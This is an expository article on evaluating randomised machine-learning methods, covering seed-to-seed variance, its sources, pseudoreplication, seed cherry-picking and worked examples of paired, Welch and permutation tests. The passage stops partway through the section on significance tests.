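# Comparing randomised machine-learning algorithms: repeated runs, significance tests and fair baselines

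## What it means to say that one learning algorithm beats another

Machine-learning research advances largely by comparing methods. A researcher trains a program with a new method, measures how well it does on examples held back for testing, and compares the score with that of an existing or simple method, the *baseline*. A score of 91 against the baseline's 90 is often too little evidence to conclude, as researchers usually do, that the new method is better, because most modern training methods involve chance. Training again can give a different score and sometimes a different winner.

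Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, recorded how much the scores of two published systems for finding names in news text varied when only the random numbers used in training changed. A network by Ma and Hovy scored between 89.88 and 91.00 on F1, a measure that balances missed names against false ones. A network by Lample and colleagues scored between 90.19 and 90.81. The first network leads by 0.81 points if its best run is compared with the second's worst, and trails by 0.93 if its worst run is compared with the second's best. A researcher who trained each network once could therefore have published either ranking in good faith.

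A *randomised algorithm* can give different results each time it is executed on the same input. Neural-network training is usually randomised because it starts from random weights and takes the training examples in random order. The random numbers come from a pseudo-random generator, and the *seed* is the number that starts it. A *run* is one complete execution of a method, normally one training followed by one evaluation, and a new seed gives a new run. Each score comes from a single run, but a claim that one method beats another is about all the runs the two methods could produce.

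Two runs can give very different results even when the methods barely differ. *Collapse, Not Invariance* (Lysikova, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) added a term to the training objective of a synthetic-speech detector. With one seed, the modified detector had an average error rate of 0.307 against the baseline's 0.349, a 12 per cent improvement. With the next seed, its error rate was 0.575, the worst of all 24 runs of that detector. The added term had so little weight that the modified method was nearly identical to the baseline, so the apparent improvement was probably luck.

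It is easy to overlook how much a score can vary between runs of the same algorithm. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) spent weeks comparing recipes for training language models to reason in Greek, and built five more training corpora in the hope of a better score. Whenever one recipe scored lower than another, they concluded that it was worse, assuming that a repeat run would give the same score. When they finally trained one recipe with three seeds, it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent, a spread larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured.

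### Trained models and the algorithms that produce them

The word "method" can mean either a learning algorithm or the predictor it produces. A learning algorithm takes a set of examples and returns a predictor, also called a trained model, which takes a new input and returns an answer. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, gave an example of choosing each. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains a predictor and builds it into the instrument, so it needs the best predictor it can find. Another company sells an e-mail program with a junk filter that will keep learning from the messages each customer flags. It has to choose the learning algorithm without seeing those messages.

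Research papers mostly make claims about algorithms, but many support them with evidence about trained models. To measure how misleading this can be, Reimers and Gurevych trained one network design 100,000 times on each of seven language tasks, changing only the seed. They split the trained models into two groups, paired each model in one group with a model in the other, and applied a standard significance test to each pair's results on the test set. Both groups came from the same algorithm, so a sound way of comparing algorithms would find a significant difference in about 5 per cent of pairs. The test found significant differences in 10.7 to 34.5 per cent of pairs, depending on the task.

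Reimers and Gurevych argue that the test correctly detected a difference in quality between two models, which can arise even when the same algorithm produced both. The mistake is to conclude from "this model is better" that "this algorithm is better". Knopov and Shvai (2026) reached a similar result by simulation in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*. They computed an interval for the difference between two methods by resampling the test items while holding the trained models fixed. Such an interval is valid for those particular models. When variation between seeds was large, however, it contained the true difference between the methods only about 53 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 95 per cent. Adding runs did not help, because the calculation ignored the variation between them.

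### Three questions, and what is random in each

Dietterich arranged the statistical questions of machine learning in a tree with nine endpoints. The branches depend on whether the researcher has one task or several, studies predictors or algorithms, wants to estimate their accuracy or choose between them, and has a lot of data or a little. *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) builds on that tree and reduces the comparisons to three: predictors on a single task, learning algorithms on a single task, and learning algorithms across multiple tasks.

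Williams borrows the distinction between fixed and random factors from experimental design. A *fixed factor* has particular values that interest the experimenter, such as the two methods being compared. A *random factor* takes values drawn from a large set of possibilities, and the experimenter wants conclusions that also hold for values not yet drawn.

| Question | Fixed factor | Random factors | How to enlarge the sample |
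|---|---|---|---|
| Two predictors, one task | The two trained models | Test examples | More test examples |
| Two learning algorithms, one task | The two algorithms | Training sets and seeds; also test examples, unless the test set is very large | More training runs |
| Learning algorithms, many tasks | The algorithms | Tasks, as well as the variation within each task | More tasks |

The last column matters most in practice. Suppose a researcher trains two networks, one with each algorithm, and tests both on 10,000 images. That is a sample of 10,000 for comparing the two trained networks, but only one run of each for comparing the algorithms, and testing on another million images would not change that. The true sample size is the number of *units of replication*, the things an experimenter repeats independently. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026)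 gives a parallel case from network engineering, in which a student simulates a million data packets in one run and reports a sample of a million, although the experiment has only one independent unit. Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication.

Demšar (2006) stresses in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* that when algorithms are compared across multiple data sets, the sample size is the number of data sets, however many times the researcher trains on each one. That number can be as small as five and is usually well below 30.

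Choosing one of the three questions does not fully determine the *estimand*, the exact quantity that a comparison tries to estimate. Researchers who all say they compare algorithms on one task may have different estimands in mind. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) defines it broadly, as the expected error averaged over training sets of a given size and over the algorithm's internal randomness. Any tuning that the algorithm does on its training data counts as part of the algorithm. *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (Huang, 2026) averages over repeated training runs of a given model and recipe. Its estimand is Δ = μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>, where μ<sub>A</sub> and μ<sub>B</sub> are the expected accuracies of methods A and B over those runs.

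Knopov and Shvai point out that benchmark studies usually measure only the difference between methods on one test set that all runs share. If one method happens to suit that test set, more runs will measure its advantage more precisely, but they can't show whether it would persist on fresh examples.

The mean score may also be the wrong thing to compare. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) distinguishes two goals. One is to compare the best model that each architecture can give, as in a leaderboard contest. Varying the seed then mostly produces inferior models that nobody would enter. The other is to compare the whole families of models that two architectures produce. Varying only the seed then covers a small and biased part of each family, because the family also includes models trained with every setting of the *hyperparameters*, the choices made before training, such as the learning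 rate. Of the two name-finding networks, Ma and Hovy's had both the highest score and the lowest. Someone who can train many times and reliably pick out a good model might prefer it, but someone who can train only once might reasonably prefer the other.

### The statistical vocabulary, worked through on ten scores

Suppose a researcher has five separate training sets for one task and a test set so large that its sampling error hardly matters. The researcher trains methods A and B once on each training set and gets these accuracies, in per cent. The numbers are invented.

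| Training set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 82 | 79 | 85 | 77 | 82 | 81 |
| Method B | 81 | 77 | 84 | 77 | 81 | 80 |
| Difference | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that A and B have the same expected accuracy over all the training sets and seeds that could have occurred. A significance test measures how badly the data fit that assumption. Here the five differences average 1 point and have a standard deviation of 0.71. The standard error of their mean, which measures how much the average of five such differences would typically differ from the true value, is 0.71/√5, or 0.32. The observed mean is 3.16 standard errors above zero.

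The *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as far from zero as this one if the null hypothesis were true. A standard t-test on the five differences gives p = 0.034. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses a threshold, by convention often 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if p falls below it. The threshold sets the *false positive rate*, which is how often the researcher would declare a difference between A and B when none exists. With a threshold of 0.05, this would happen in about one in twenty repetitions of the whole experiment, provided the test's assumptions hold.

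*Power* is the probability that the test detects a difference of a stated size. If the true difference were one point and the true standard deviation 0.71, the test would have a power of about 66 per cent with five training sets, so it would miss the difference in about one experiment in three.

A *confidence interval* gives a range for the difference. Here the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.12 to 1.88 points. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals computed this way would contain the true difference. This interval excludes zero, which is consistent with the p-value, but A's true advantage could still be trivial or close to two points.

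*Effect size* measures how large a difference is, separately from how certain it is. The simplest measure is the difference itself, here one point. Williams also describes Cohen's d, the mean difference divided by a standard deviation. A d of 0.2 is usually called small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Dividing by the standard deviation of the differences gives 1.41, a very large effect, while dividing by the standard deviation of accuracies within each method, about 3 points, gives 0.33. Readers therefore need to know which standard deviation a reported d uses.

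The gap between those two values comes from *pairing*. Both methods used the same five training sets, and some sets were plainly better than others: both did well on the third and badly on the fourth. Williams writes the loss of method i on case j as

z<sub>ij</sub> = μ + α<sub>i</sub> + β<sub>j</sub> + ε<sub>ij</sub>

where μ is the overall mean, α<sub>i</sub> the effect of the method, β<sub>j</sub> the effect of the shared case (here a training set) and ε<sub>ij</sub> the remaining noise. Subtracting B's result from A's on the same case removes β<sub>j</sub>, and only the methods' effects and the noise remain. A researcher who ignored the pairing and treated the scores as two unrelated groups of five would get p = 0.62 and an interval from −3.4 to 5.4 points. With a true difference of one point, that analysis would detect it less than one time in ten.

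Neither A nor B changed between p = 0.034 and p = 0.62, which is a good reason not to read too much into a p-value. Williams quotes three principles from a statement by the American Statistical Association. The first is that a p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, so 0.034 does not mean a 3.4 per cent chance that A and B are equal. The second is that a scientific conclusion should not rest only on whether p passes a threshold. The third is that a p-value measures neither the size of an effect nor its importance. With the same spread of differences but 200 training sets, a mean advantage of a tenth of a point would also reach p < 0.05. The opposite mistake, which is at least as common, is to treat a large p-value, such as the 0.62 above, as evidence that two methods perform equally well. Knopov and Shvai warn that papers routinely do this after two or three runs.

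### From classifier tests to deep learning

Dietterich's 1998 paper began the systematic study of tests for comparing learning algorithms. It examined five tests by simulation and concluded that researchers should never use two of them, both widespread at the time, because they produced false positives too often. In 2006 Demšar turned to comparisons over many data sets. A survey of papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning between 1999 and 2003 showed that only a quarter to a half of the relevant papers, depending on the year, used any statistical procedure to compare methods overall. Deep learning then made the random seed a concern in its own right. Huang describes a series of studies that documented how sensitive results are to random initialisation: Henderson and colleagues in reinforcement learning and Lucic and colleagues in image-generating networks, both in 2018,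 Dodge and colleagues in the fine-tuning of language models in 2020, and Bouthillier and colleagues in supervised vision in 2021. Researchers have been slow to change their practice. In March 2026 Williams wrote that only one of five papers reviewed for a recent leading conference compared models satisfactorily.

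## Why repeated runs differ, and which sources of variation to randomise

Several parts of a training run can vary by chance, from the choice of training examples to the order in which a processor adds numbers. A researcher who repeats a run has to decide which of these to let vary, and that decision determines what they can conclude from the results.

### Where chance enters

The first source of variation is the data. A training set is a sample of possible examples, and another sample would have produced a somewhat different predictor. The test set is also a sample, so a predictor can score well because the test set happens to contain examples that suit it. Most researchers have only one data set, so they imitate a fresh sample by splitting their data into new training and test sets, or by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing training examples at random with replacement and testing on the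 examples left out.

The training program then gives the network random initial weights, the numbers that training will adjust. It shuffles the examples and works through them in small batches, changing the weights a little after each one, so a different shuffle leads to a different series of changes. Many programs also use *data augmentation*, which alters examples at random, for instance by cropping or mirroring an image. *Dropout*, another common technique, switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step.

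Hyperparameter search adds another source of variation. A random search tries random combinations of settings, while the results of a grid search depend on someone's choice of starting point and spacing. In either case, the winning setting may have scored best partly because of luck in the particular runs used to judge it.

The last source is the hardware. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A graphics processor splits long sums among many units working in parallel, so the order can change between runs. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), a study of image generators, lists this effect as a source of variation, along with software that chooses between algorithms automatically. A seed does not control this variation. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, could switch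 it off in one widely used library, but training then took roughly 15 per cent longer.

Code may not use the seed for every source of variation that a seed could control. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports standard deviations over three seeds, but its program used the seed only for the initial weights and dropout. It didn't use the seed to shuffle the data, so all three runs used the training examples in the same order.

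The quality of the random-number generator, by contrast, rarely matters. Antunes (2025), in *The influence of the random numbers quality on the results*, ran several programs 30 times with each of seven generators. In one digit-recognition program, the good generators gave indistinguishable results, while a notoriously poor one lowered accuracy from about 97.5 to 94.4 per cent. The main exception was a reinforcement-learning task (learning by trial and error), where performance improved with the quality of the generator.

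### How much each source contributes

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured the sources of variation separately on five tasks: classifying images, outlining objects in images, two language tasks, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source within training, they trained the model 200 times, varying only that source. They measured numerical noise with another 200 runs, keeping every seed fixed. To study tuning, they ran 20 independent searches with each of three methods: random search, a grid search with slightly shifted grids, and Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next setting. Each search could try up to 200 settings.

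Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the data order. Hyperparameter search contributed, on average, about as much as the initial weights. Repeating a run with only new initial weights, which was considered good practice at the time, therefore misses most of the variation. The total variation was about as large as a typical published improvement on the state of the art.

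Data sampling contributed the most variation, largely because test sets are small. If a predictor answers correctly with probability p and is tested on m independent questions, the standard deviation of its measured accuracy is √(p(1−p)/m). With p = 0.9, that is 0.95 percentage points for 1,000 questions and 0.3 points for 10,000. This formula roughly matched the variation Bouthillier and colleagues saw when they resampled the data of their three classification tasks.

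The ranking of the smaller sources is less settled. Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source and found that all of them produced almost the same amount of variation. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the initial weights varied, 0.25 for data order, 0.23 for augmentation and 0.22 for numerical noise. When all four varied together, it was 0.26 points, compared with the 0.47 expected if their effects were independent and additive.

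To explain this, they changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the computer could represent and kept everything else the same. After three passes through the training data, the altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by more than 10 points. By the end of training, both accuracies were close to 90 per cent, but the networks were different. Repeating the experiment with other weights produced roughly as much variation in final accuracy as any ordinary source of randomness. Training amplifies tiny differences, so any one source of randomness, however small, produces most of the variation, and a second adds little.

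Recent measurements on larger models show the same overlap. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a language model with 300 million parameters five times in each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the loss, the measure of error that training is designed to reduce, was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. Two separate effects of this size would have combined to about 0.0105, although five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

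In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) studied image generators using FID, a score that compares the statistics of generated and real images. Across 25 trainings with everything varying, FID had a mean of 34.7 and a standard deviation of 0.44. When only one source varied, the standard deviation was 0.34 for the random noise that this kind of training injects at every step, 0.29 for initial weights and 0.22 for data order. The variances from these three sources again sum to more than the total variance. Numerical noise behaved differently here than in the small classifier. Across 24 trainings with identical seeds, the final weights typically differed by 5 or 6 per cent of their overall size, yet the standard deviation of FID was only 0.047. Neither result can be assumed for a new system, but a few runs with identical seeds will show which applies.

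When a model is trained in several stages, repeating only the last stage misses the variation from the earlier ones. *GSLM2* (2026) trains an encoder to represent speech and then trains a language model on the encoder's output. Retraining the encoder accounted for an estimated 67 to 98 per cent of the training variance, depending on the metric. The later stage can also contribute more of the variance. Knopov and Shvai analysed the MultiBERTs, whose makers pretrained 25 copies of the language model BERT from different seeds and then fine-tuned each copy for particular tasks with five seeds. The pretraining seed accounted for about 38 per cent of the variance on two tasks and 13 per cent on a third.

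How far back each repeated run should start depends on the claim being tested. A comparison of two fine-tuning methods can start every run from the same published model if the conclusion is only about that model. Testing a method that changes pretraining requires new pretraining runs. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports three seeds for its final training stage, all started from the same intermediate model, and states that the spread of their results does not measure variation in the full pipeline.

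### Real differences between runs, and luck with the test questions

Two runs can score differently because one produced a better model, or because the two models happened to make different mistakes on a finite test. Knopov and Shvai separate these possibilities with a two-level model. The true accuracy of run s, which an unlimited test set would reveal, is

θ<sub>s</sub> = μ + a<sub>s</sub>

where μ is the method's expected accuracy and a<sub>s</sub> is the amount by which this run is better or worse. The variance of a<sub>s</sub> is the *seed-level variance*, σ². A finite test set adds error to the measurement, and the average variance of that error is the *item-level variance*, v. If every run gets its own fresh test questions, then

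variance of one run's score = σ² + v.

Suppose σ is 1 point, accuracy is about 90 per cent and each test has 1,000 questions. Then v is 0.9, and one score has a variance of 1.9 and a standard deviation of 1.38 points. With 10,000 questions, v falls to 0.09 and the standard deviation to 1.04 points. A larger test would hardly help, because most of the remaining variation is between the trained models. Averaging over k runs divides both parts of the variance by k.

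All runs usually share one test set, so the spread between them does not show how much the results depend on which examples that set happens to contain. The table gives Knopov and Shvai's results for two public collections of trained models. One contains 1,000 runs of a very small network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The other is the MultiBERTs, here with one fine-tuning run per pretrained copy. The last column is calculated from √(p(1−p)/m).

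| Task | Runs | Test items | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | Standard deviation from redrawing the test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.487 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 25 | 277 | 0.628 | 0.061 | 0.029 |
| SST-2 (is a text positive or negative?) | 25 | 872 | 0.920 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| MNLI (like RTE, with varied kinds of text) | 25 | 9,815 | 0.843 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

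The three language tasks used the same models and recipe, yet the spread on RTE was almost thirty times that on MNLI. A researcher therefore cannot use a standard deviation from another task. On SST-2 and MNLI, the runs differed by less than the formula for redrawn test items would give. This is possible because the runs largely agreed, with all 25 answering the same 82 per cent of SST-2 items correctly. For a claim about that particular test set, the observed variance between runs is the right one to use, and adding v would overstate the uncertainty.

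Differences between runs on a fixed test set may be a poor guide to which model is better. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times with the same settings. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan then scored every network on each half of the test set. The quarter of runs that did best on one half averaged only 0.02 points better than the rest on the other half. True accuracy had an estimated variance about 20 times smaller than that of test-set accuracy, or a standard deviation of roughly 0.03 points, so the networks were about equally good even though they misclassified different images.

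This result depends on the training. Jordan found large real differences between runs when training was much shorter, and when fine-tuning the large version of BERT but not the base version. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) repeated the analysis with 10,000 runs of a very fast training method. In every setting, true accuracy varied at least five times less than test-set accuracy. This training was also short, but it converged quickly, so the number of passes through the data is a poor guide to whether runs differ in quality.

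When most of the variance comes from the test items, adding test data helps more than adding seeds. *Beyond Differences* (2026), which compares methods for estimating treatment effects, used a new test set for each seed. The choice of test set accounted for a median of 88 per cent of the variance in the difference between two methods on one metric, and 70 per cent on another.

The random seed can have a small or large effect on a large language model's results. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model from three seeds, and its average scores on a set of tasks were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. On a grammar test, however, the estimated effect of the proposed method ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so whether the method seemed to help depended on the seed. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents further trained a 4-billion-parameter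 model. Most standard deviations across three seeds were between 1 and 3 points, but one reached 6.9.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos retrained a model of about 35 billion parameters with three seeds, and its score varied more with the seed than with any change of data or recipe. The standard deviation across seeds was 4.4 points, but three runs are too few to estimate it well, and its 95 per cent interval ran from 2.3 to 27.7 points. They kept one accuracy result, a 6.9-point difference between training recipes, which is also smaller than the 7.7-point gap between the best and worst seeds but rests on 15 separately trained models instead of one pair. Other properties hardly changed with the seed. All three models reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning varied only from 132 to 152 words.

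### Why holding a source fixed can make an average less reliable

Giving every run the same data split, initial weights or hyperparameters makes the results agree more closely. But if the goal is to estimate how well a method performs in general, the average then depends partly on whether those fixed choices happened to favour the method.

To see why, write the score of run i as

Y<sub>i</sub> = μ + F + E<sub>i</sub>

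where F is the effect of the fixed choices, shared by all runs in the experiment, and E<sub>i</sub> is everything that varies independently between runs. Let V be the total variance of one run's score, counting the different values F could have taken had the researcher made the fixed choices afresh. Let ρ be the share of V that comes from F. This is also the correlation between any two runs in the experiment. Averaging k runs shrinks the part due to E but leaves F untouched:

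variance of the mean = ρV + (1−ρ)V/k = V/k + ((k−1)/k)ρV.

In the second form, which Bouthillier and colleagues give, V/k is the variance the average would have if the runs were independent, and the other term is what the correlation adds. As k grows, the variance approaches ρV instead of zero. The next table gives the standard deviation of the average for V = 1, where a single run has a standard deviation of one point.

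| Number of runs | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.71 |

With ρ = 0.5, a hundred runs estimate the mean about as precisely as two independent runs. The usual error bar is too small because it uses only the observed spread between runs. Ten such runs would have an observed standard deviation of about 0.71 points, which gives a standard error of 0.71/√10, or 0.22. The true standard error is 0.74, more than three times as large.

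Bouthillier and colleagues compared designs that tune hyperparameters only once with an ideal design that makes every choice afresh for each run, including the hyperparameter search. When only the initial weights varied, up to 100 runs gave an estimate no better than about two ideal runs would, even on the task where this design did best. When only the data split varied, the estimate was as good as one from 2 to 10 ideal runs, depending on the task. When everything except the hyperparameter search varied, it was as good as one from 2 to 100. Randomising more sources therefore improved the estimate without extra training.

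Retuning for every run takes much more computation than tuning once. If a search tries T settings, k runs with retuning need about k·T trainings, whereas tuning once and then repeating the final training needs about k + T. With k = 100 and T = 200, that is 20,000 trainings against 300. Bouthillier and colleagues needed 1,070 hours of computing time for 100 runs of the ideal design, which retunes for every run, and 21 hours when they tuned only once.

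A compromise is to repeat the hyperparameter search a few times. Suppose the search is the only fixed source and accounts for a tenth of the variance. One search followed by 100 runs gives a standard deviation of 0.33 points, as in the table. Five independent searches, each followed by 20 runs, would give √(0.1/5 + 0.9/100), or 0.17 points. This halves the error with about 1,100 trainings, a small fraction of the number the ideal design needs.

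Whether to retune depends on what the paper is trying to estimate. If it claims that a recipe with stated settings works, those settings are part of the method and should stay fixed. If it claims that one architecture is better than another once both are tuned, the search for settings is part of the method, and the error bar should include the variation from that search. Similarly, a claim about one benchmark can keep its test set, but a claim about the task in general needs several splits or several test sets. Splits of one data set share examples, which causes problems that a later section discusses.

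In a paired comparison of methods A and B, fixed choices that affect both equally cancel out of the difference in their scores. But a lucky hyperparameter search for A raises only A's score, so it shifts the difference in A's favour.

### What counts as a run

The formula also shows why some kinds of repetition add little information. Training programs often save *checkpoints*, copies of the model at successive points in one run. These share the same initial weights and data order, and each continues training from the one before. If any two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.9, the average of five is only as precise as 1.09 independent runs. A researcher who trains three models, saves five checkpoints of each and tests them all on 1,000 questions has three runs to compare, even though the results file contains 15,000 answers.

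*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) follows this rule by counting each training run from one initialisation seed as one replicate. It treats checkpoints, and further training started from them, as repeated measurements of the original run. When it fits curves to these measurements, it either gives each run its own baseline level or calculates standard errors that allow for correlation within a run.

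In reinforcement learning, an *episode* is one attempt at the task, such as one game. A thousand episodes played by one trained agent count as only one training run, and so do repeated answers from one language model. As a safe default, Krishnamachari recommends reducing each independent run to one number, such as its mean score, and calculating every statistic from those numbers.

Some methods have a second source of randomness that a researcher can average out within each run. *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* (2026) studies networks that learn through random feedback connections. In its original experiments, it averages the results from three sets of feedback connections for each seed that controls the model and data order, and counts that average as one observation. It also warns against counting a reused seed number as a new replicate. Training networks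 of four widths with seeds 1 to 5 gives five runs at each width, not 20 repetitions of one experiment.

### Crashed runs and chosen seeds

Scores from repeated runs often have a long tail of bad results. A minority of the 1,000 CIFAR-10 runs that Knopov and Shvai analysed produced much worse networks, the worst scoring 8 points below the median. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each, on either image classification or time-series forecasting. Of the 122 score distributions they analysed, 39 differed substantially from a normal distribution, and 37 of those came from forecasting. Forecasting models also produced almost three times as many unusually poor runs as image classifiers. Models with good average scores could still produce such runs, as could larger models.

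A small experiment can miss this tail. If a method fails in one run out of 20, five runs will contain no failure 77 per cent of the time, and ten runs 60 per cent of the time. Knopov and Shvai warn that researchers who use so few runs can conclude that two methods are equivalent when one occasionally fails outright. They recommend inspecting the individual scores and studying the failure rate in its own right.

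A researcher can repeat a run that crashed because of a power cut, since the interruption had nothing to do with the method. But if a run failed because training diverged, meaning that the weights grew out of control, the failure is a result. Replacing that seed with one that trains successfully changes the estimand from the method's expected score to its expected score when training succeeds. That can be a useful number if the paper also reports how often training fails. Runs that use up their budget before reaching a target are also informative, and *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* records them as lower bounds on the amount of data needed.

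Choosing seeds after seeing their scores causes the opposite error. Suppose a method's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of five runs will be about 1.2 points above the mean, and the best of ten about 1.5. A researcher who reports the best of ten runs for a new method and a single run for the baseline should expect a lead of about 1.5 points even if the methods are identical.

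The gap between the best run and the average can be far larger when the distribution has a long upper tail. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained a language model with random rewards to see what it could learn without being told which answers were right. In one condition, the model started at 13.5 per cent accuracy on arithmetic problems. The best of 16 runs reached 80.0 per cent, but the average gain was only 4.5 percentage points. They report both numbers and are interested in what training can occasionally achieve. A paper that gave only the best run would badly mislead readers about what to expect.

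Researchers have long known that seeds can be searched in this way. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, scanned up to 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10. According to Jordan, the scan found seeds whose accuracies differed by 1.3 points, while the top two methods on that benchmark were less than one point apart for most of its history. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, reviewed 415 papers and warn that selecting seeds, deliberately or not, can create a false impression of progress. *Position* (2026), a paper on making research verifiable, suggests that selecting the best checkpoint from several training attempts may explain some results that nobody can reproduce.

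Keeping the best of several runs can still be a legitimate method. When real differences between models are large, as with the large version of BERT, someone who needs one good model should train several and choose among them using validation data separate from the test set. A run is then the whole procedure, such as training ten models and keeping one. A fair comparison repeats that procedure and allows the baseline the same number of attempts. Otherwise, it is enough to fix the list of seeds before the experiment and report the result from every one. Seeds used while developing the method should stay out of the final comparison, as they do in *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry*, because the researcher may have shaped the method around their results.

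### Why sharing a seed number need not create a useful pair

Researchers often train methods A and B with the same seeds, say 1 to 10, and analyse the ten differences in score. If A and B each have variance V and their scores have correlation r within a pair, the variance of a difference is 2V(1−r). With V = 1, this variance is 1 when r = 0.5, 2 when r = 0 and 2.8 when r = −0.4. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) points out that the paired analysis is valid in all three cases, but is more precise than independent runs only if r is positive.

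Running methods A and B with the same seed does not guarantee that their results will be positively correlated. The seed starts the random number generator at the same place, but the two programs may use the numbers for different things. If B has one extra layer, the numbers that set a particular weight in A may set an unrelated weight in B, and all later random choices may shift too. Even when the initial weights match exactly, training can amplify a small difference between the methods until the shared start has little effect on their results.

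Knopov and Shvai found that sharing seeds helped in some comparisons but not in others. In two comparisons of small CIFAR-10 networks, each with ten shared seeds, the correlations between paired scores were −0.23 and −0.44. Ten pairs are too few to distinguish these values from zero, but there was no sign that sharing seeds had helped. In another experiment, they measured how closely two methods' scores agreed on individual test images. The correlation was 0.878 when the runs shared a seed and 0.876 when they did not, so sharing a seed made practically no difference.

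Pairing runs helps more when the paired runs share something that strongly affects the result. On SST-2, scores from two fine-tuning learning rates had a correlation of 0.48 when each pair started from the same pretrained copy of BERT. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, the baseline's average score varied by 0.5 points across three seeds, while the gain measured within each seed varied by 0.2 points. Researchers should therefore give both methods the same data splits, starting models or data order, and run a pilot experiment to check whether the paired scores rise and fall together.

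## Testing a difference between two methods on one task

Suppose a researcher trains methods A and B five times each, with a different seed for each run, and tests all ten models on the same large test set. The accuracies, in per cent, are again invented.

| Method | Scores of the five runs | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81.2, 82.0, 81.5, 83.1, 80.9 | 81.74 | 0.86 |
| B | 80.1, 81.0, 80.6, 81.8, 79.9 | 80.68 | 0.76 |

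A leads by 1.06 points, but the two sets of scores overlap. Several standard tests suit this design. They all assume independent runs, so they don't apply to runs trained on overlapping splits of one data set, which the next section covers. Their null hypotheses differ, so what a small p-value is evidence for depends on the test.

### Welch's t-test

Welch's test divides the gap between the means by its estimated standard error:

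t = (x̄<sub>A</sub> − x̄<sub>B</sub>) / √(s<sub>A</sub>²/n<sub>A</sub> + s<sub>B</sub>²/n<sub>B</sub>)

Here x̄ is a method's mean score, s its standard deviation and n its number of runs. The standard error is √(0.743/5 + 0.577/5), or 0.514 points, so t = 2.06. To turn t into a p-value, the researcher also needs the degrees of freedom, which describe how well the data pin down the standard error:

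ν = (s<sub>A</sub>²/n<sub>A</sub> + s<sub>B</sub>²/n<sub>B</sub>)² / [(s<sub>A</sub>²/n<sub>A</sub>)²/(n<sub>A</sub>−1) + (s<sub>B</sub>²/n<sub>B</sub>)²/(n<sub>B</sub>−1)]

This gives ν = 7.9 and p = 0.07. The 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from −0.13 to 2.25 points.

The null hypothesis is that the two methods have the same expected score. Unlike Student's original t-test, the test allows their variances to differ. It does assume that the scores are roughly normal, or that there are enough of them for their means to be roughly normal. With only a few runs and a skewed or bimodal distribution, the actual false positive rate can exceed the nominal 5 per cent.

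Even a test that works perfectly will sometimes find a difference that does not exist. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two groups of five runs of the same reinforcement-learning program on Half-Cheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged body learns to run. Welch's test gave p = 0.031. To measure how often this happens, they took 42 runs of one algorithm and repeatedly drew two groups from them at random. With five runs per group, Welch's test found a significant difference slightly more than 5 per cent of the time. They suspect the excess arose because the scores seemed to have two peaks.

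### Permutation tests and the Mann–Whitney test

A permutation test does not assume that the scores are normally distributed. If A and B do not differ, the labels "A" and "B" are arbitrary, so every way of dividing the ten scores into two groups of five was equally likely. In 20 of the 252 possible divisions, the group means differ by at least 1.06 points in either direction, so p = 20/252, or 0.079.

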